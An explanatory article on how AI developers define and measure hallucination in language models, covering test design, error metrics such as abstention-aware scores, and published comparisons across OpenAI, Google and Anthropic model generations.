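# Measuring hallucination in language models: developers' internal evaluations and comparisons across model generations

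## What hallucination means and how a developer tests for it

A hallucination is content that a language model makes up and presents as true. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn from enormous amounts of text to produce plausible sentences, which can still be false. A model may give a wrong date, describe a court case that never took place, or include a figure in a summary that isn't in the original document. The companies that build these models test each new one for such errors and usually publish the results beside those of the previous model. The results often appear in a system card, a document that reports the developer's tests of a model's safety and behaviour.

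The *GPT-4 System Card*, which OpenAI published with the model in March 2023, defines "hallucinate" as to "produce content that is nonsensical or untruthful in relation to certain sources". OpenAI concedes in a footnote that the word makes software sound human, but uses it anyway. The card then defines hallucination separately for two settings.

An open-domain hallucination is a false statement about the world that a model makes confidently, without any supplied text to check it against. In an example from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), a question described an American guitarist and rock singer, the son of an actor, whose first name is Elvis. GPT-4 chose the surname Presley, but the right answer is Perkins. A closed-domain hallucination occurs when a model told to use only the supplied material adds something that the material does not contain. OpenAI's example is an article summary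 that includes information missing from the article.

Fabricated content is a safety problem as well as a quality problem because people adjust how much they trust a model. OpenAI warned in 2023 that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users who get right answers on subjects they know come to trust the model on subjects they don't. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model errs in 20% of its answers and its users catch 90% of the errors, so 2% of answers mislead someone. If its successor errs in only 5% of answers, but its more trusting users catch only 20% of the errors, 4% of answers mislead someone. A hallucination test measures how often the model errs, but not how often users notice.

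### Factuality, faithfulness and a case in between

Academic researchers more often speak of factuality and faithfulness. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines a factuality hallucination as text that conflicts with knowledge of the world, and a faithfulness hallucination as text that is untrue to the input. These correspond roughly to open-domain and closed-domain hallucinations. The second match is less exact because another survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), also counts ignored instructions and self-contradiction as failures of faithfulness.

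A statement can fail a closed-domain test for hallucination and pass an open-domain one. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) examined what the summarising models of that period added to or distorted in news articles. More than 70% of their one-sentence summaries contained hallucinations. Over 90% of the added material that a reader could not infer from the article was wrong. The small remainder was true, so an open-domain test would accept it, but a closed-domain test counts it as an error because the article does not support it.

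Definitions also differ on what counts as an open-domain error. *HalluLens* (2025), a public benchmark, judges answers against the model's training data, so an answer that was correct when the data ended but is now out of date is not a hallucination. Under OpenAI's 2023 wording, the same answer counts as false. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) concludes that comparing results across benchmarks partly means comparing definitions.

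Web search makes open-domain and closed-domain hallucinations harder to tell apart. Suppose a user asks for a town's population, and the model searches, opens the council's page, which gives 12,000, and answers 21,000. This seems open-domain, because the answer is a false statement about the world in response to a general question. It also seems closed-domain, because the right figure was in text the model had retrieved, and a grader needs only that text to catch the mistake. But it doesn't quite fit OpenAI's closed-domain definition, because nobody told the model to use only that page.

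Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has a category that does fit the town case. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, "input hallucination" covers inventing or materially misrepresenting the contents of files, tool outputs or earlier user messages. A retrieved web page is a tool output, so the town case is a closed-domain error. If the council's page had been wrong and the model had copied it correctly, the user would have been just as misinformed, but there would have been no input hallucination. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) traces this kind of confusion to conflating the source of an error with the standard used to judge it. A developer designing a test needs to specify the standard.

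### The five parts of a test

Every test of this kind needs prompts, something to check the answers against, a grader, a metric, and an older model for comparison. Changing any of them can change the score even if the new model stays the same.

The prompts are rarely a sample of ordinary use. For GPT-4, OpenAI wrote nine sets of factual questions designed to elicit errors. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, it used ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error, with identifying details removed. Hard cases help distinguish strong models, which would all score near the top on easy ones, but the resulting error rates describe little beyond the test set. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI says it expects error rates on flagged conversations to be much higher than in production and tells readers not to confuse the two.

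A closed-domain test checks answers against a supplied document, while an open-domain test requires someone to establish the truth first. For GPT-4, OpenAI collected real-world material that had been flagged as non-factual, reviewed it and prepared a correct version "where it was possible to do so". This presumably excluded questions on which the reviewers could not settle the facts, which may be the ones where users most need a careful answer.

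Then a human or machine grader compares the answer with the reference. OpenAI used both kinds of grader for GPT-4's closed-domain test, and the machine grader was GPT-4 itself, given instructions but no examples. Graders make mistakes, which distort the results more as models improve. A grader that wrongly fails 3% of correct answers barely changes the measured error rate of a model that errs 40% of the time, but it nearly doubles the measured rate of a model that errs 4% of the time.

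The metric turns the grader's verdicts into a number. OpenAI reports two metrics for Astra, one for whether a response contains any factual error and one for whether it repeats the error that the user flagged. A new model can avoid the flagged error but make a different one, in which case it passes on the second metric and fails on the first. Tests with short factual questions usually have three verdicts: right, wrong, and abstention, which means the model declined to answer. The score then depends on how the formula treats abstentions.

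Finally, the developer runs an older model on the same prompts, because it chose them for their difficulty and a rate of 4% means little without another to compare it with. A rate copied from an old system card is not a good substitute. OpenAI explains, of its safety benchmarks, that policies, graders and datasets change over time, and that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with new ones. OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives figures for both models on an "internal hallucination benchmark" but leaves the entries for Anthropic's and Google's models blank. The figures are evidence that OpenAI improved on its own earlier work, but they can't be used to compare Astra with its rivals.

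### What makes a test internal

An internal evaluation is one that a developer runs on its own models, usually with unpublished prompts and its own grading. Some evaluations are more internal than others. Anthropic ran most of its tests of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house, but for factual questions it used the public portion of AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anyone with access to the models can check those results by asking the same questions, but nobody outside OpenAI can do this with OpenAI's hallucination benchmark.

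Developers have a sound reason to keep test prompts private. Models train on text from the internet, so published questions and answers may end up in the training data, which is called contamination. A model can then score well because it has already seen the test. In the GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI disclosed that parts of BIG-bench, a public collection of test tasks, had entered the training data, and it left those results out. Research cited in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) found that score inflation grows with the amount of contamination and the size of the model. When prompts come from users' conversations, user privacy is another reason to withhold them.

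Keeping a test secret in this way keeps it off the internet, but the developer still holds both the test and the training data, so the two could overlap. For GPT-4, OpenAI built its open-domain test from flagged real-world material and also used data from earlier models such as ChatGPT to train the model to hallucinate less. OpenAI may have kept the two sets of data separate, but readers of the system card can't check.

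Readers also cannot see which results a developer left unpublished. *Double Blind Evals* describes how a leading laboratory tried 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and published the best scorer. Outsiders have some chance of uncovering this on a leaderboard, but almost none on an internal test. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) makes the general point that private evaluations keep the questions sealed but give up the openness that would let others audit the results.

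Developers could, though, publish much of what is missing from system cards without revealing the test questions. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation and grammar benchmark, keeps its live test items private but publishes its methods, its results, some sample items and a check of its automated graders against professional annotators. *EvalCards* (2025) and *Evaluation Cards* (2026), two proposed reporting standards, call for similar details, including the metric, the prompting set-up and the choice of comparison model. The Astra card gives few of these details. In a Fortune article, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) quotes the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who found "barely any details about the evaluation" in the card, not even the number of test items.

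Publishing the number of answers tested would reveal nothing sensitive, and readers need it to judge how precise an error rate is. If a rate of 4.2% comes from 500 independent answers, chance alone gives it a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points in either direction. With 5,000 answers, the margin is about 0.6 points.

### Percentage points and relative reductions

A developer can express the same improvement in two ways. If the error rate falls from 10% to 5%, it has fallen by five percentage points, or by 50% relative to the starting rate. The relative figure nearly always looks more impressive, but it doesn't show how common the errors were to begin with, since a fall from 1% to 0.5% is also a 50% reduction.

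Gains in percentage points are also hard to interpret without a starting rate. In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI reported gains over GPT-3.5 of 19 points in open-domain tests and 29 points in closed-domain tests, without giving the starting rates. If GPT-3.5 had erred on 60% of the open-domain questions, a 19-point gain would have removed about a third of its errors, compared with about three quarters if it had erred on 25%. Percentage points are also easy to confuse with relative percentages. For example, PC Gamer's *New ChatGPT bot is out, promises to hallucinate less* reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was "29% better" in one setting and "19% better" in the other.

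Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found that the hallucination rates it listed changed on the afternoon of release and returned to their original values by the following evening.

| Version of the launch post | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, and again from the next day | 12.2% | 4.2% | 8.0 | 66% |
| In between | 9.4% | 2.0% | 7.4 | 79% |

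So the version in between improved less in points but more in relative terms. OpenAI's spokesperson told Fortune that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact model version, the surrounding software and the particular run. That noise matters little for a score near 50%, but a drop of about two points would halve a rate of 4.2%. When error rates are this low, the relative reduction is less stable than the reduction in points, so it is safest to look for both underlying rates and ignore the headline percentage.

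### Closed-book tests and tests with web search

Whether the model is allowed to look things up also affects every result. Anthropic's factual questions for Mythos 5.1 were closed-book, meaning the model had neither web search nor a knowledge base, so the result depends on what the model retained from training and whether it declines to answer when it has retained too little. With search turned on, the same questions instead test whether the model finds a good page and reports it correctly. The typical error is then a misreading, as in the example of the town, rather than a false recollection.

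Neither result can substitute for the other. A poor closed-book score may matter little in a product that looks up nearly everything, and a good one is weak evidence that the model will report a retrieved page accurately. Test conditions may also differ from the product's in less visible ways. OpenAI notes in the launch post that it ran its evaluations in a research environment or through its API, which other companies' software uses to reach the model. ChatGPT's answers can differ somewhat because its standing instructions and available tools are different.

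## The first published comparisons, 2022 to 2023

In 2022 OpenAI published an early comparison of how often two of its models made things up. It published a better-known comparison for GPT-4 in March 2023, and Google published its first Gemini report that December. The models are long obsolete and their error rates don't show how often current products make errors, but developers still use much the same methods.

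### InstructGPT

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could continue almost any text but often failed to do what the user asked. InstructGPT was GPT-3 with three further stages of training. First, OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that contractors had written. Contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people will rate an answer. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

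*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared InstructGPT with GPT-3 on prompts from OpenAI's customers. Contractors from a team of about 40 rated each answer and marked yes or no for "hallucination", so an answer with one invented detail counted the same as an answer with ten. On closed-domain tasks such as summarising, they found made-up information in 41% of GPT-3's answers and 21% of InstructGPT's.

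A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. About 377 of the 3,196 test prompts (11.8%) were closed-domain. If the contractors rated one answer per model to each, the margin of error on each rate would be 4 or 5 percentage points. The test prompts came from customers whose data OpenAI had not used for training. But Ouyang and colleagues pooled the results for three sizes of model because they had too little data to separate them, so the 21% is not the rate for any single model.

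It is less clear what the gap measures. In one of the paper's sample tasks, the prompt contained an article about unemployment claims and asked for two bullet points, one on a positive trend and one on a negative trend. GPT-3 simply carried on writing the article, adding new statistics and a quotation from an economist whom the article never mentioned. That is certainly made-up content, but GPT-3 had not attempted the task at all. Part of the fall from 41% to 21% therefore probably came from InstructGPT following instructions, which is a different improvement from summarising more accurately. (The contractor's own model answer put the previous week's claims at 860,000, where the article has 866,000. A strict grader would have failed it.)

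The comparison of 41% with 21% also skips the model in between. In OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the announcement that preceded the paper, OpenAI gave these rates:

| Model | Answers with made-up content |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 41.4% |
| Trained only to imitate contractors' answers | 7.8% |
| InstructGPT | 17.2% |

The InstructGPT figure differs from the paper's 21%, perhaps because the paper covers two variants of the final model. By either figure, the last two stages of training more than doubled the hallucination rate.

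One possible reason is that OpenAI told the contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness when they ranked answers for training, and reversed that priority only for the final evaluation. The imitation-only model may also have written shorter answers, which leave less room for invention. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the same kind of model did well on a separate test of toxic language because its answers were very short or degenerate. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers overall, even though the imitation-only model made up the least. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that the usual combination of imitation and reinforcement learning often leads models to state more false facts, and identified causes in both stages.

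To measure open-domain errors, Ouyang and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a public set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. But a model could easily be truthful without being useful. When the prompt told models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain, one mid-sized variant's answers were truthful 93% of the time but both truthful and informative only 19% of the time.

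### GPT-4's 19 and 29 points

OpenAI found that GPT-4 outscored the latest version of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, by 19 percentage points in open-domain tests and 29 in closed-domain tests.

OpenAI describes the open-domain test in two ways. The system card mentions the flagged real-world material, while the technical report mentions the nine "adversarially-designed" sets of questions, for which graders compared the model's answers with ideal answers from humans. Both report a 19-point gain over the same model, so they probably describe the same test. If so, "adversarially-designed" may mean little more than choosing material on which models had already failed.

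A chart in the technical report shows accuracy in each of the nine subject categories for GPT-4 and three earlier versions of ChatGPT. The breakdown would show a decline in one subject that an average gain could hide, but OpenAI reports significant gains in all nine. Readers can estimate the older models' accuracy in each category from the height of the bars, but they can't work out the overall accuracy without knowing how many questions each category contained.

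Accuracy measures hallucination imperfectly. A perfect score means that every answer agreed with the human ideal, so a model that said "I don't know" would presumably lose the point without stating anything false. Or suppose a model knows the answers to 50% of the questions and makes up the rest, while its successor knows 69% and makes up the rest. Accuracy rises by 19 points and users see fewer false answers, but the new model is just as likely to invent an answer when it doesn't know one.

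The card gives a single result for the closed-domain test and doesn't explain how the human ratings and GPT-4's own grading each contributed to it.

OpenAI did not give GPT-3.5's error rates, so the table shows the relative reduction in errors for three hypothetical rates, calculated by dividing each gain by each rate. This assumes that each answer either passes or fails.

| If GPT-3.5 erred on | Open-domain: GPT-4's error rate | Fewer errors | Closed-domain: GPT-4's error rate | Fewer errors |
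|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of items | 6% | 76% | impossible | – |
| 50% of items | 31% | 38% | 21% | 58% |
| 75% of items | 56% | 25% | 46% | 39% |

A 19-point gain on the open-domain test is consistent with GPT-4 having nearly solved the test, as in the first row, or still failing more than half of it, as in the last.

GPT-4 scored 29 points higher than GPT-3.5 on the closed-domain test, so GPT-3.5 must have failed on at least 29% of the items. Yet InstructGPT, an older model, had made things up in only 21% of closed-domain answers in 2022. The 2023 test was probably harder or more strictly graded, though GPT-3.5 may have been worse than InstructGPT. The two results therefore aren't directly comparable, even though OpenAI measured the same kind of error about a year apart.

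### Training against the errors in the test

To train GPT-4 to hallucinate less, OpenAI used a separate method for each kind of error.

To reduce open-domain hallucinations, OpenAI collected ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged as not factual. It added comparisons in which people had labelled the better answer, and trained its reward models on both. It then used reinforcement learning to train GPT-4 to give answers that those models scored highly.

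For closed-domain hallucinations, GPT-4 generated the training data itself:

1. GPT-4 answers a prompt, for example by summarising an article.
2. GPT-4 receives the prompt and its answer, with an instruction to list all the hallucinations.
3. If it lists any, GPT-4 rewrites the answer without them.
4. GPT-4 checks the new answer in the same way. If it finds no hallucinations, OpenAI keeps the old and new answers as a pair. Otherwise the process repeats, up to five times.

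The reward model learns from these pairs to score the rewritten answer above the original. Suppose the summary says a factory fire injured twelve people, but the article gives no number. If GPT-4 lists the number and removes it, the reward model learns to penalise that kind of addition. If GPT-4 overlooks the number, it stays in both versions and the reward model learns nothing from it. If GPT-4 wrongly lists a detail that is in the article, the reward model learns to penalise an accurate statement.

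This makes the closed-domain result hard to interpret, because GPT-4 also graded the test. Any kind of invention that GPT-4 tended to overlook would have survived training and then gone unnoticed in the automatic part of the test. The human ratings were a safeguard against this, but OpenAI did not publish them separately, so readers cannot tell whether people found the same 29-point improvement.

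The open-domain problem is milder. Developers routinely take training and test data from the same kind of source, and this is a fair way to test whether the training worked. It is still unclear whether the two sets shared items, because the GPT-4 card doesn't describe a split like InstructGPT's, which separated the data by customer.

Even with a clean split between training and test data, the test covers only errors that users notice and report. Users may well flag the wrong year for a famous battle but will probably miss a wrong page number in an obscure citation. Errors like the second would rarely appear in the training data or the test, so a 19-point gain is weak evidence about them. The same limitation applies to the user-flagged sets that OpenAI built later.

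OpenAI reports that its work on hallucinations raised accuracy on TruthfulQA to about 60%, from about 30% for an earlier version. Before this later training, GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on the test, so most of the gain seems to have come from the training rather than from a more capable underlying model. This suggests that the training also helped on questions OpenAI had not collected, but OpenAI says in a footnote that it did not check whether TruthfulQA questions had entered the data for this stage.

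Before the later training, GPT-4 was well calibrated on a set of multiple-choice exam questions, meaning that answers it gave a probability of 80% were right about 80% of the time. The later training made it much less well calibrated. So although GPT-4 became more accurate on a test of misconceptions, its probabilities became less useful for spotting the errors that remained.

### Details that OpenAI left out

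For its hallucination tests of GPT-4, OpenAI did not publish the number of items, the prompts, a margin of error or the accuracy of the graders.

The number of questions matters even for a gain as large as 19 points. If GPT-3.5 was right half the time and each model answered 100 questions, the margin of error on the gain would be about 13 points. With 1,000 questions, it would be about 4 points. Results for individual categories would be less certain than the overall figure because each category has only some of the questions.

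The effect of grading errors depends on whether they favour one model. If the grader gave the wrong verdict on a random 10% of answers, a true gain of 24 points would be measured as 19, and OpenAI would have understated its progress. If the grader was more lenient towards GPT-4's answers than GPT-3.5's, OpenAI would have overstated it. Comparing a sample of GPT-4's verdicts with human verdicts, separately for each model, would show whether the errors favoured one of them.

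In the same documents, OpenAI described another test in the kind of detail that would have answered many of the open questions about its hallucination tests. This test measured whether people preferred answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. OpenAI collected one answer from each model to each of 5,214 prompts from ChatGPT and its API, then showed each pair in random order to labellers who did not know which model had written which answer. The labellers preferred GPT-4's answer on 70.2% of prompts.

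The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the hallucination training from the other changes between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, how it built the dataset and its training method, citing competition and safety. OpenAI would have needed to test GPT-4 with and without the hallucination training to measure its effect.

### Gemini 1.0, with and without factuality training

Google published a comparison closer to that design in *Gemini* (2023), its technical report on Gemini 1.0, which it first released in December 2023 and later revised. In the factuality tests, Google compared two versions of Gemini Pro, its mid-sized model. One had no training aimed specifically at factuality, and the other had completed the final stage of training. This comparison is better evidence about the effect of training than one between generations, although the two versions may have differed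 in other ways too.

The first of three tests was closed-book, with prompts ranging from "Who is the prime minister of India?" to a request for a 500-word speech in favour of renewable energy. Annotators fact-checked each response by hand. The second test, for attribution, required the model to stick to supplied material, such as when turning part of a meeting transcript into an email. Annotators checked whether the source supported the response. The third test, for hedging, used prompts that the model could not properly answer, because the question contained a false premise or the supplied text did not contain the answer. An automatic system checked whether the model acknowledged the problem.

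| Test | Without factuality training | After the final stage of training |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book: inaccurate responses | 6.7% (5.8–7.8%) | 3.8% (3.1–4.8%) |
| Attribution: support from the source | 40.2% (37.9–42.5%) | 60.0% (57.6–62.1%) |
| Hedging: correct hedges | 0% | 69.3% |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which allow for chance variation in the sample. The before and after ranges don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain either improvement. The width of the intervals suggests that each test had roughly 2,000 independent answers.

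Google writes that the rate of inaccuracy "is halved", but it fell from 6.7% to 3.8%, a reduction of 43%. Google also describes the attribution result as a 50% increase, which is correct in relative terms. The score rose by 20 percentage points, from 40% to 60%, which reduced the shortfall from full support by a third.

A model that replied "I can't answer that" to everything would get a perfect score for hedging and presumably make no factual errors in the closed-book test. The table doesn't show how often the trained version hedged on questions it could have answered, so some of the fall in inaccurate responses may have come from answering fewer questions rather than answering them better.

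The report also compares models with and without tools such as web search. An early version of Gemini Pro with tools scored 68.0% on Natural Questions, a public set of questions from Google searches, compared with 59.0% for a similar version without them. On RealTime QA, which asks about current events, tools raised the score from 39.2% to 70.8%. The gain was larger on RealTime QA, where the model's training data was most likely to be out of date, and a closed-book test would not measure it.

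*Google's Gemini AI launches to the public* (Liedtke and O'Brien, 2023) quotes the claim "We made a ton of progress in what's called factuality". The three factuality tests support that claim for the training that Google added to Gemini Pro. They don't show progress since PaLM 2, Google's previous model, because none of them compared Gemini with it.

Google later relied more on public benchmarks and compared model generations. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) cites three public benchmarks, covering facts recalled from memory, faithfulness to supplied documents and hallucinations in summaries. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) reported on FACTS, its own suite of factuality benchmarks. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, the error rate fell by 55% on questions that required web search and by 35% on questions that the model had to answer from memory.

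## Short factual questions answered from memory

The simplest hallucination tests consist of questions with answers only a few words long, such as the year a bridge opened or the winner of a minor scientific prize. The model answers without access to outside sources, and a grader compares the answer with a reference. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all tested their models this way, partly because checking a date takes much less work than checking an essay.

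A developer can reduce a model's wrong answers by getting it to answer more questions correctly or to abstain more often. Accuracy, which OpenAI reported for GPT-4 in 2023, measures only the first change. The newer tests count abstentions separately from wrong answers, so they can measure both.

### Where the questions come from

| Test | Compiled by | Questions | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | OpenAI | 4,326 | Yes |
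| SimpleQA Verified | Google | 1,000 | Yes |
| PersonQA | OpenAI | Not given | No |
| 100Q-Hard | Anthropic | 100 | No |
| AA-Omniscience | Artificial Analysis | 6,000 | 600 of them |

OpenAI released SimpleQA in late 2024. Each question has a single answer that shouldn't change over time. The writers kept a question only if a GPT-4-class model got it wrong in at least one of several attempts. A second person then answered each question independently, and OpenAI dropped the questions where the two people disagreed. OpenAI estimated that about 3% of the remaining questions were still faulty, for example because reputable sources conflict. Like grading errors, faulty questions matter more as models improve.

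Choosing questions that existing models failed keeps a test difficult but puts those models at a disadvantage. Suppose two models can each correctly answer 70% of a large pool of questions, and their failures are independent. If the developer keeps only the questions that the first model failed, the first scores 0% and the second scores 70%, although they are equally accurate on the full pool. SimpleQA's filter had a milder effect, because a single failure was enough to keep a question and because models trained on similar text tend to fail on similar questions. Even so, the filter may explain part of the gap between GPT-4-era models and later ones. Comparing two later models avoids most of the problem.

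In 2025, Google researchers published SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up subset of OpenAI's SimpleQA. They removed near-duplicates and questions with wrong reference answers, balanced the topics, and set an acceptable range for some numerical answers.

OpenAI's PersonQA and Anthropic's 100Q-Hard are private, so they are harder to describe. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) describes PersonQA as a dataset of "questions and publicly available facts about people" and includes it among the tests meant to elicit hallucinations. 100Q-Hard consists of questions written by people, and Anthropic originally chose obscure ones that led its Claude 2 models, now long obsolete, to give dubious answers.

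Jackson, Keating and colleagues drew the AA-Omniscience questions from authoritative academic and industry sources. The questions cover 42 economically relevant topics in six domains, so they are closer to what a professional might need to look up than to quiz trivia. Artificial Analysis (2025) released a tenth of them to help developers build more reliable models, and reports that this public subset matches the full set in topic mix and model performance.

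### Right, wrong or abstained

Another language model usually grades the answers. Under SimpleQA's rules, an answer is correct if it contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. An answer is incorrect if it contradicts the reference in any way, even if it is hedged. Anything else counts as not attempted.

Suppose the question is when a certain bridge opened, and the reference answer is 1932. "It opened in 1932" is correct. "I don't know" counts as an abstention, and so does "sometime in the 1930s", which is true but doesn't give the year. "I'm not certain, but I think it was 1931" is wrong.

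These tests count a tentative wrong answer the same as a confident one, although a user is less likely to rely on the tentative one. If a new model makes as many bad guesses as its predecessor but labels them as guesses, its score stays the same. The error rate also covers more than fabrication. A model that gives a date that is one year off has probably misremembered it, while a model that names a prize-winner who doesn't exist has made something up, but the grader marks both as wrong.

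### Four measures from the same verdicts

Let *c*, *w* and *a* be the shares of questions that the model answers correctly, answers incorrectly and declines to answer, so that *c* + *w* + *a* = 1. Developers and testers combine these shares into several different metrics, and they call more than one of them the "hallucination rate".

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | *w* | Wrong answers as a share of all questions |
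| Accuracy when attempting | *c* / (*c* + *w*) | Right answers as a share of the questions the model tried to answer |
| AA hallucination rate | *w* / (*w* + *a*) | Wrong answers as a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly |
| Net score | *c* − *w* | Right answers minus wrong answers |

Artificial Analysis calls the third measure "hallucination rate". Its AA-Omniscience Index is the net score multiplied by 100, so it ranges from −100 to 100, and a model with equal numbers of right and wrong answers scores zero.

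In September 2025, OpenAI published SimpleQA results for two of its small models. The results show how much the measures can differ. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the rest are calculated using the formulas.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right (*c*) | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong (*w*, the error rate) | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained (*a*) | 1% | 52% |
| Accuracy when attempting | 24% | 46% |
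| AA hallucination rate | 99% | 33% |
| Net score | −51 points | −4 points |

On accuracy alone, the newer model is slightly worse. But it gave about a third as many wrong answers, because it abstained on half the questions while o4-mini answered nearly all of them. (In April 2025 OpenAI had put o4-mini at 20% right and 79% wrong on the same test, so differences of a few points between publications mean little. The fall from 75% to 26% is much too large to explain that way.)

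A simplified case shows why the AA hallucination rate separates the two so sharply. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and gets all of those right. On the rest, it answers wrongly a share *g* of the time and otherwise abstains. The share of right answers is then *c* = *k*, and the share of wrong answers is *w* = *g*(1 − *k*). Since *w* + *a* = 1 − *c* = 1 − *k*, the hallucination rate *w*/(*w* + *a*) equals *g*, the model's tendency to guess. In practice the match is slightly inexact, because lucky guesses count as right answers.

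In this simple model, the error rate is the share of questions a system doesn't know the answer to, multiplied by how often it guesses on those questions. For o4-mini, that is 76% × 99%, or 75%. For gpt-5-thinking-mini, it is 78% × 33%, or 26%. The first share is about the same for both systems, so nearly all the improvement came from guessing less.

The AA hallucination rate can also mislead in the other direction, rising when a model learns more and makes no more errors. Suppose an old model answers 50% of questions correctly, answers 20% incorrectly and abstains on 30%, for an AA hallucination rate of 40%. Its successor learns the answers to two thirds of the questions that the old model declined, and nothing else changes. The new model answers 70% correctly, answers 20% incorrectly and abstains on 10%. Its AA hallucination rate is 67%, because the questions it still doesn't answer correctly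 are mostly ones on which the old model was already overconfident.

The net score has a different weakness. A model that replied "I don't know" to every question would score zero, which is better than either of OpenAI's small models, and its error rate and AA hallucination rate would also be zero. Only the share of right answers would show that it was useless. Readers therefore need at least two of the three shares, and they can calculate the rest if a developer publishes *c* and *w*.

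### OpenAI's models and the reversal of 2025

OpenAI's first SimpleQA results suggested that reasoning models, which work through a question at length before answering, would hallucinate less. In *Introducing SimpleQA*, OpenAI reported that the early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini declined to answer more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which answer without that step. OpenAI suggested that the reasoning models might be using the extra step to recognise when they lacked the knowledge to answer. o1-mini and GPT-4o mini got fewer questions right than their larger counterparts, which OpenAI attributed to smaller models having less knowledge of the world.

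OpenAI also used SimpleQA to test whether models can tell which of their answers are likely to be wrong. When researchers asked for a confidence level as a percentage, every model overstated it, but its more confident answers were right more often. When they asked a model the same question 100 times, answers that came up more often were also more likely to be right. The models of 2024 therefore had some usable information about the limits of their knowledge, and a developer could in principle train such a model to abstain when it is least confident, without teaching it new facts.

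Hallucination rates rose in the next generation. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that o3, its new flagship reasoning model, had a hallucination rate of 33% on PersonQA, about twice the 16% of its predecessor, o1. The smaller o4-mini reached 48%.

The system card doesn't give the denominator for these rates. It describes both tests as measuring accuracy on attempted answers, but in that case each model's accuracy and hallucination rate would add up to 100%. For o1 on PersonQA, they add up to 63%. The simplest reading is that both rates are shares of all questions and that the model abstained on the rest. The last four columns of the table are based on that reading.

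| Test and model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when attempting | AA hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA: o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 75% | 30% | +31 |
| PersonQA: o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 64% | 80% | +26 |
| PersonQA: o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 43% | 75% | −12 |
| SimpleQA: o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 52% | 83% | +3 |
| SimpleQA: o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 49% | 100% | −2 |
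| SimpleQA: o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 20% | 99% | −59 |

Alternatively, accuracy may be a share of all questions and the hallucination rate a share of attempted ones. In that case, o1 would have answered about 9% of the PersonQA questions wrongly and o3 about 29%, so the reversal would be even larger.

OpenAI explained that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", which produces more right answers as well as more wrong ones. This is consistent with the PersonQA results, where o3 attempted 92 of every 100 questions and o1 attempted 63. The 29 extra attempts produced 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones, so about 41% of the net increase was correct, compared with 75% of o1's own answers. We would expect a lower success rate if o3 was attempting questions that o1 had good reason to decline. But the totals don't rule out that o3 also got some questions wrong that o1 had got right. OpenAI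 could check this by comparing the two models question by question.

This explanation describes what o3 did but not why a more capable model became so much more willing to guess, and OpenAI wrote that more research was needed to understand the cause. OpenAI's suggestion from the year before may have been right about o1-preview, but o3 also reasons and it answered practically every SimpleQA question, so longer reasoning does not by itself lead a model to abstain.

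OpenAI called the effect minor on SimpleQA. That is partly because o1 had already attempted 91% of the questions, so o3 could not attempt many more. The error rate rose from 44% for o1 to 51% for o3, which attempted nearly every question, while the share of right answers rose by only two points. With more than 4,000 questions, the seven-point rise in errors is very unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the two-point gain in right answers is much less certain.

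OpenAI attributed o4-mini's result to its size, saying that smaller models have less knowledge and tend to hallucinate more. The table supports the first part, since o4-mini's accuracy on PersonQA was 11 points lower than o1's. But a model with less knowledge can still decline to answer. If o4-mini had guessed as rarely as o1 did on the questions it couldn't answer, its error rate would have been about 19% rather than 48%. Most of the gap between the two models' error rates therefore came from o4-mini guessing more often.

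The reversal ended later in 2025, when gpt-5-thinking-mini, another small reasoning model, abstained on half of the SimpleQA questions. Within a few months, OpenAI had shown that its models' abstention rates could rise or fall sharply with little change in how many questions they answered correctly.

### Anthropic's models

When Anthropic released Claude 2.1 in November 2023, it reported half as many false statements as from Claude 2.0. It tested the model on difficult factual questions and counted admissions of uncertainty separately from wrong answers. Claude 2.1 was more likely than Claude 2.0 to express uncertainty, so at least part of the improvement came from guessing less, as with gpt-5-thinking-mini two years later.

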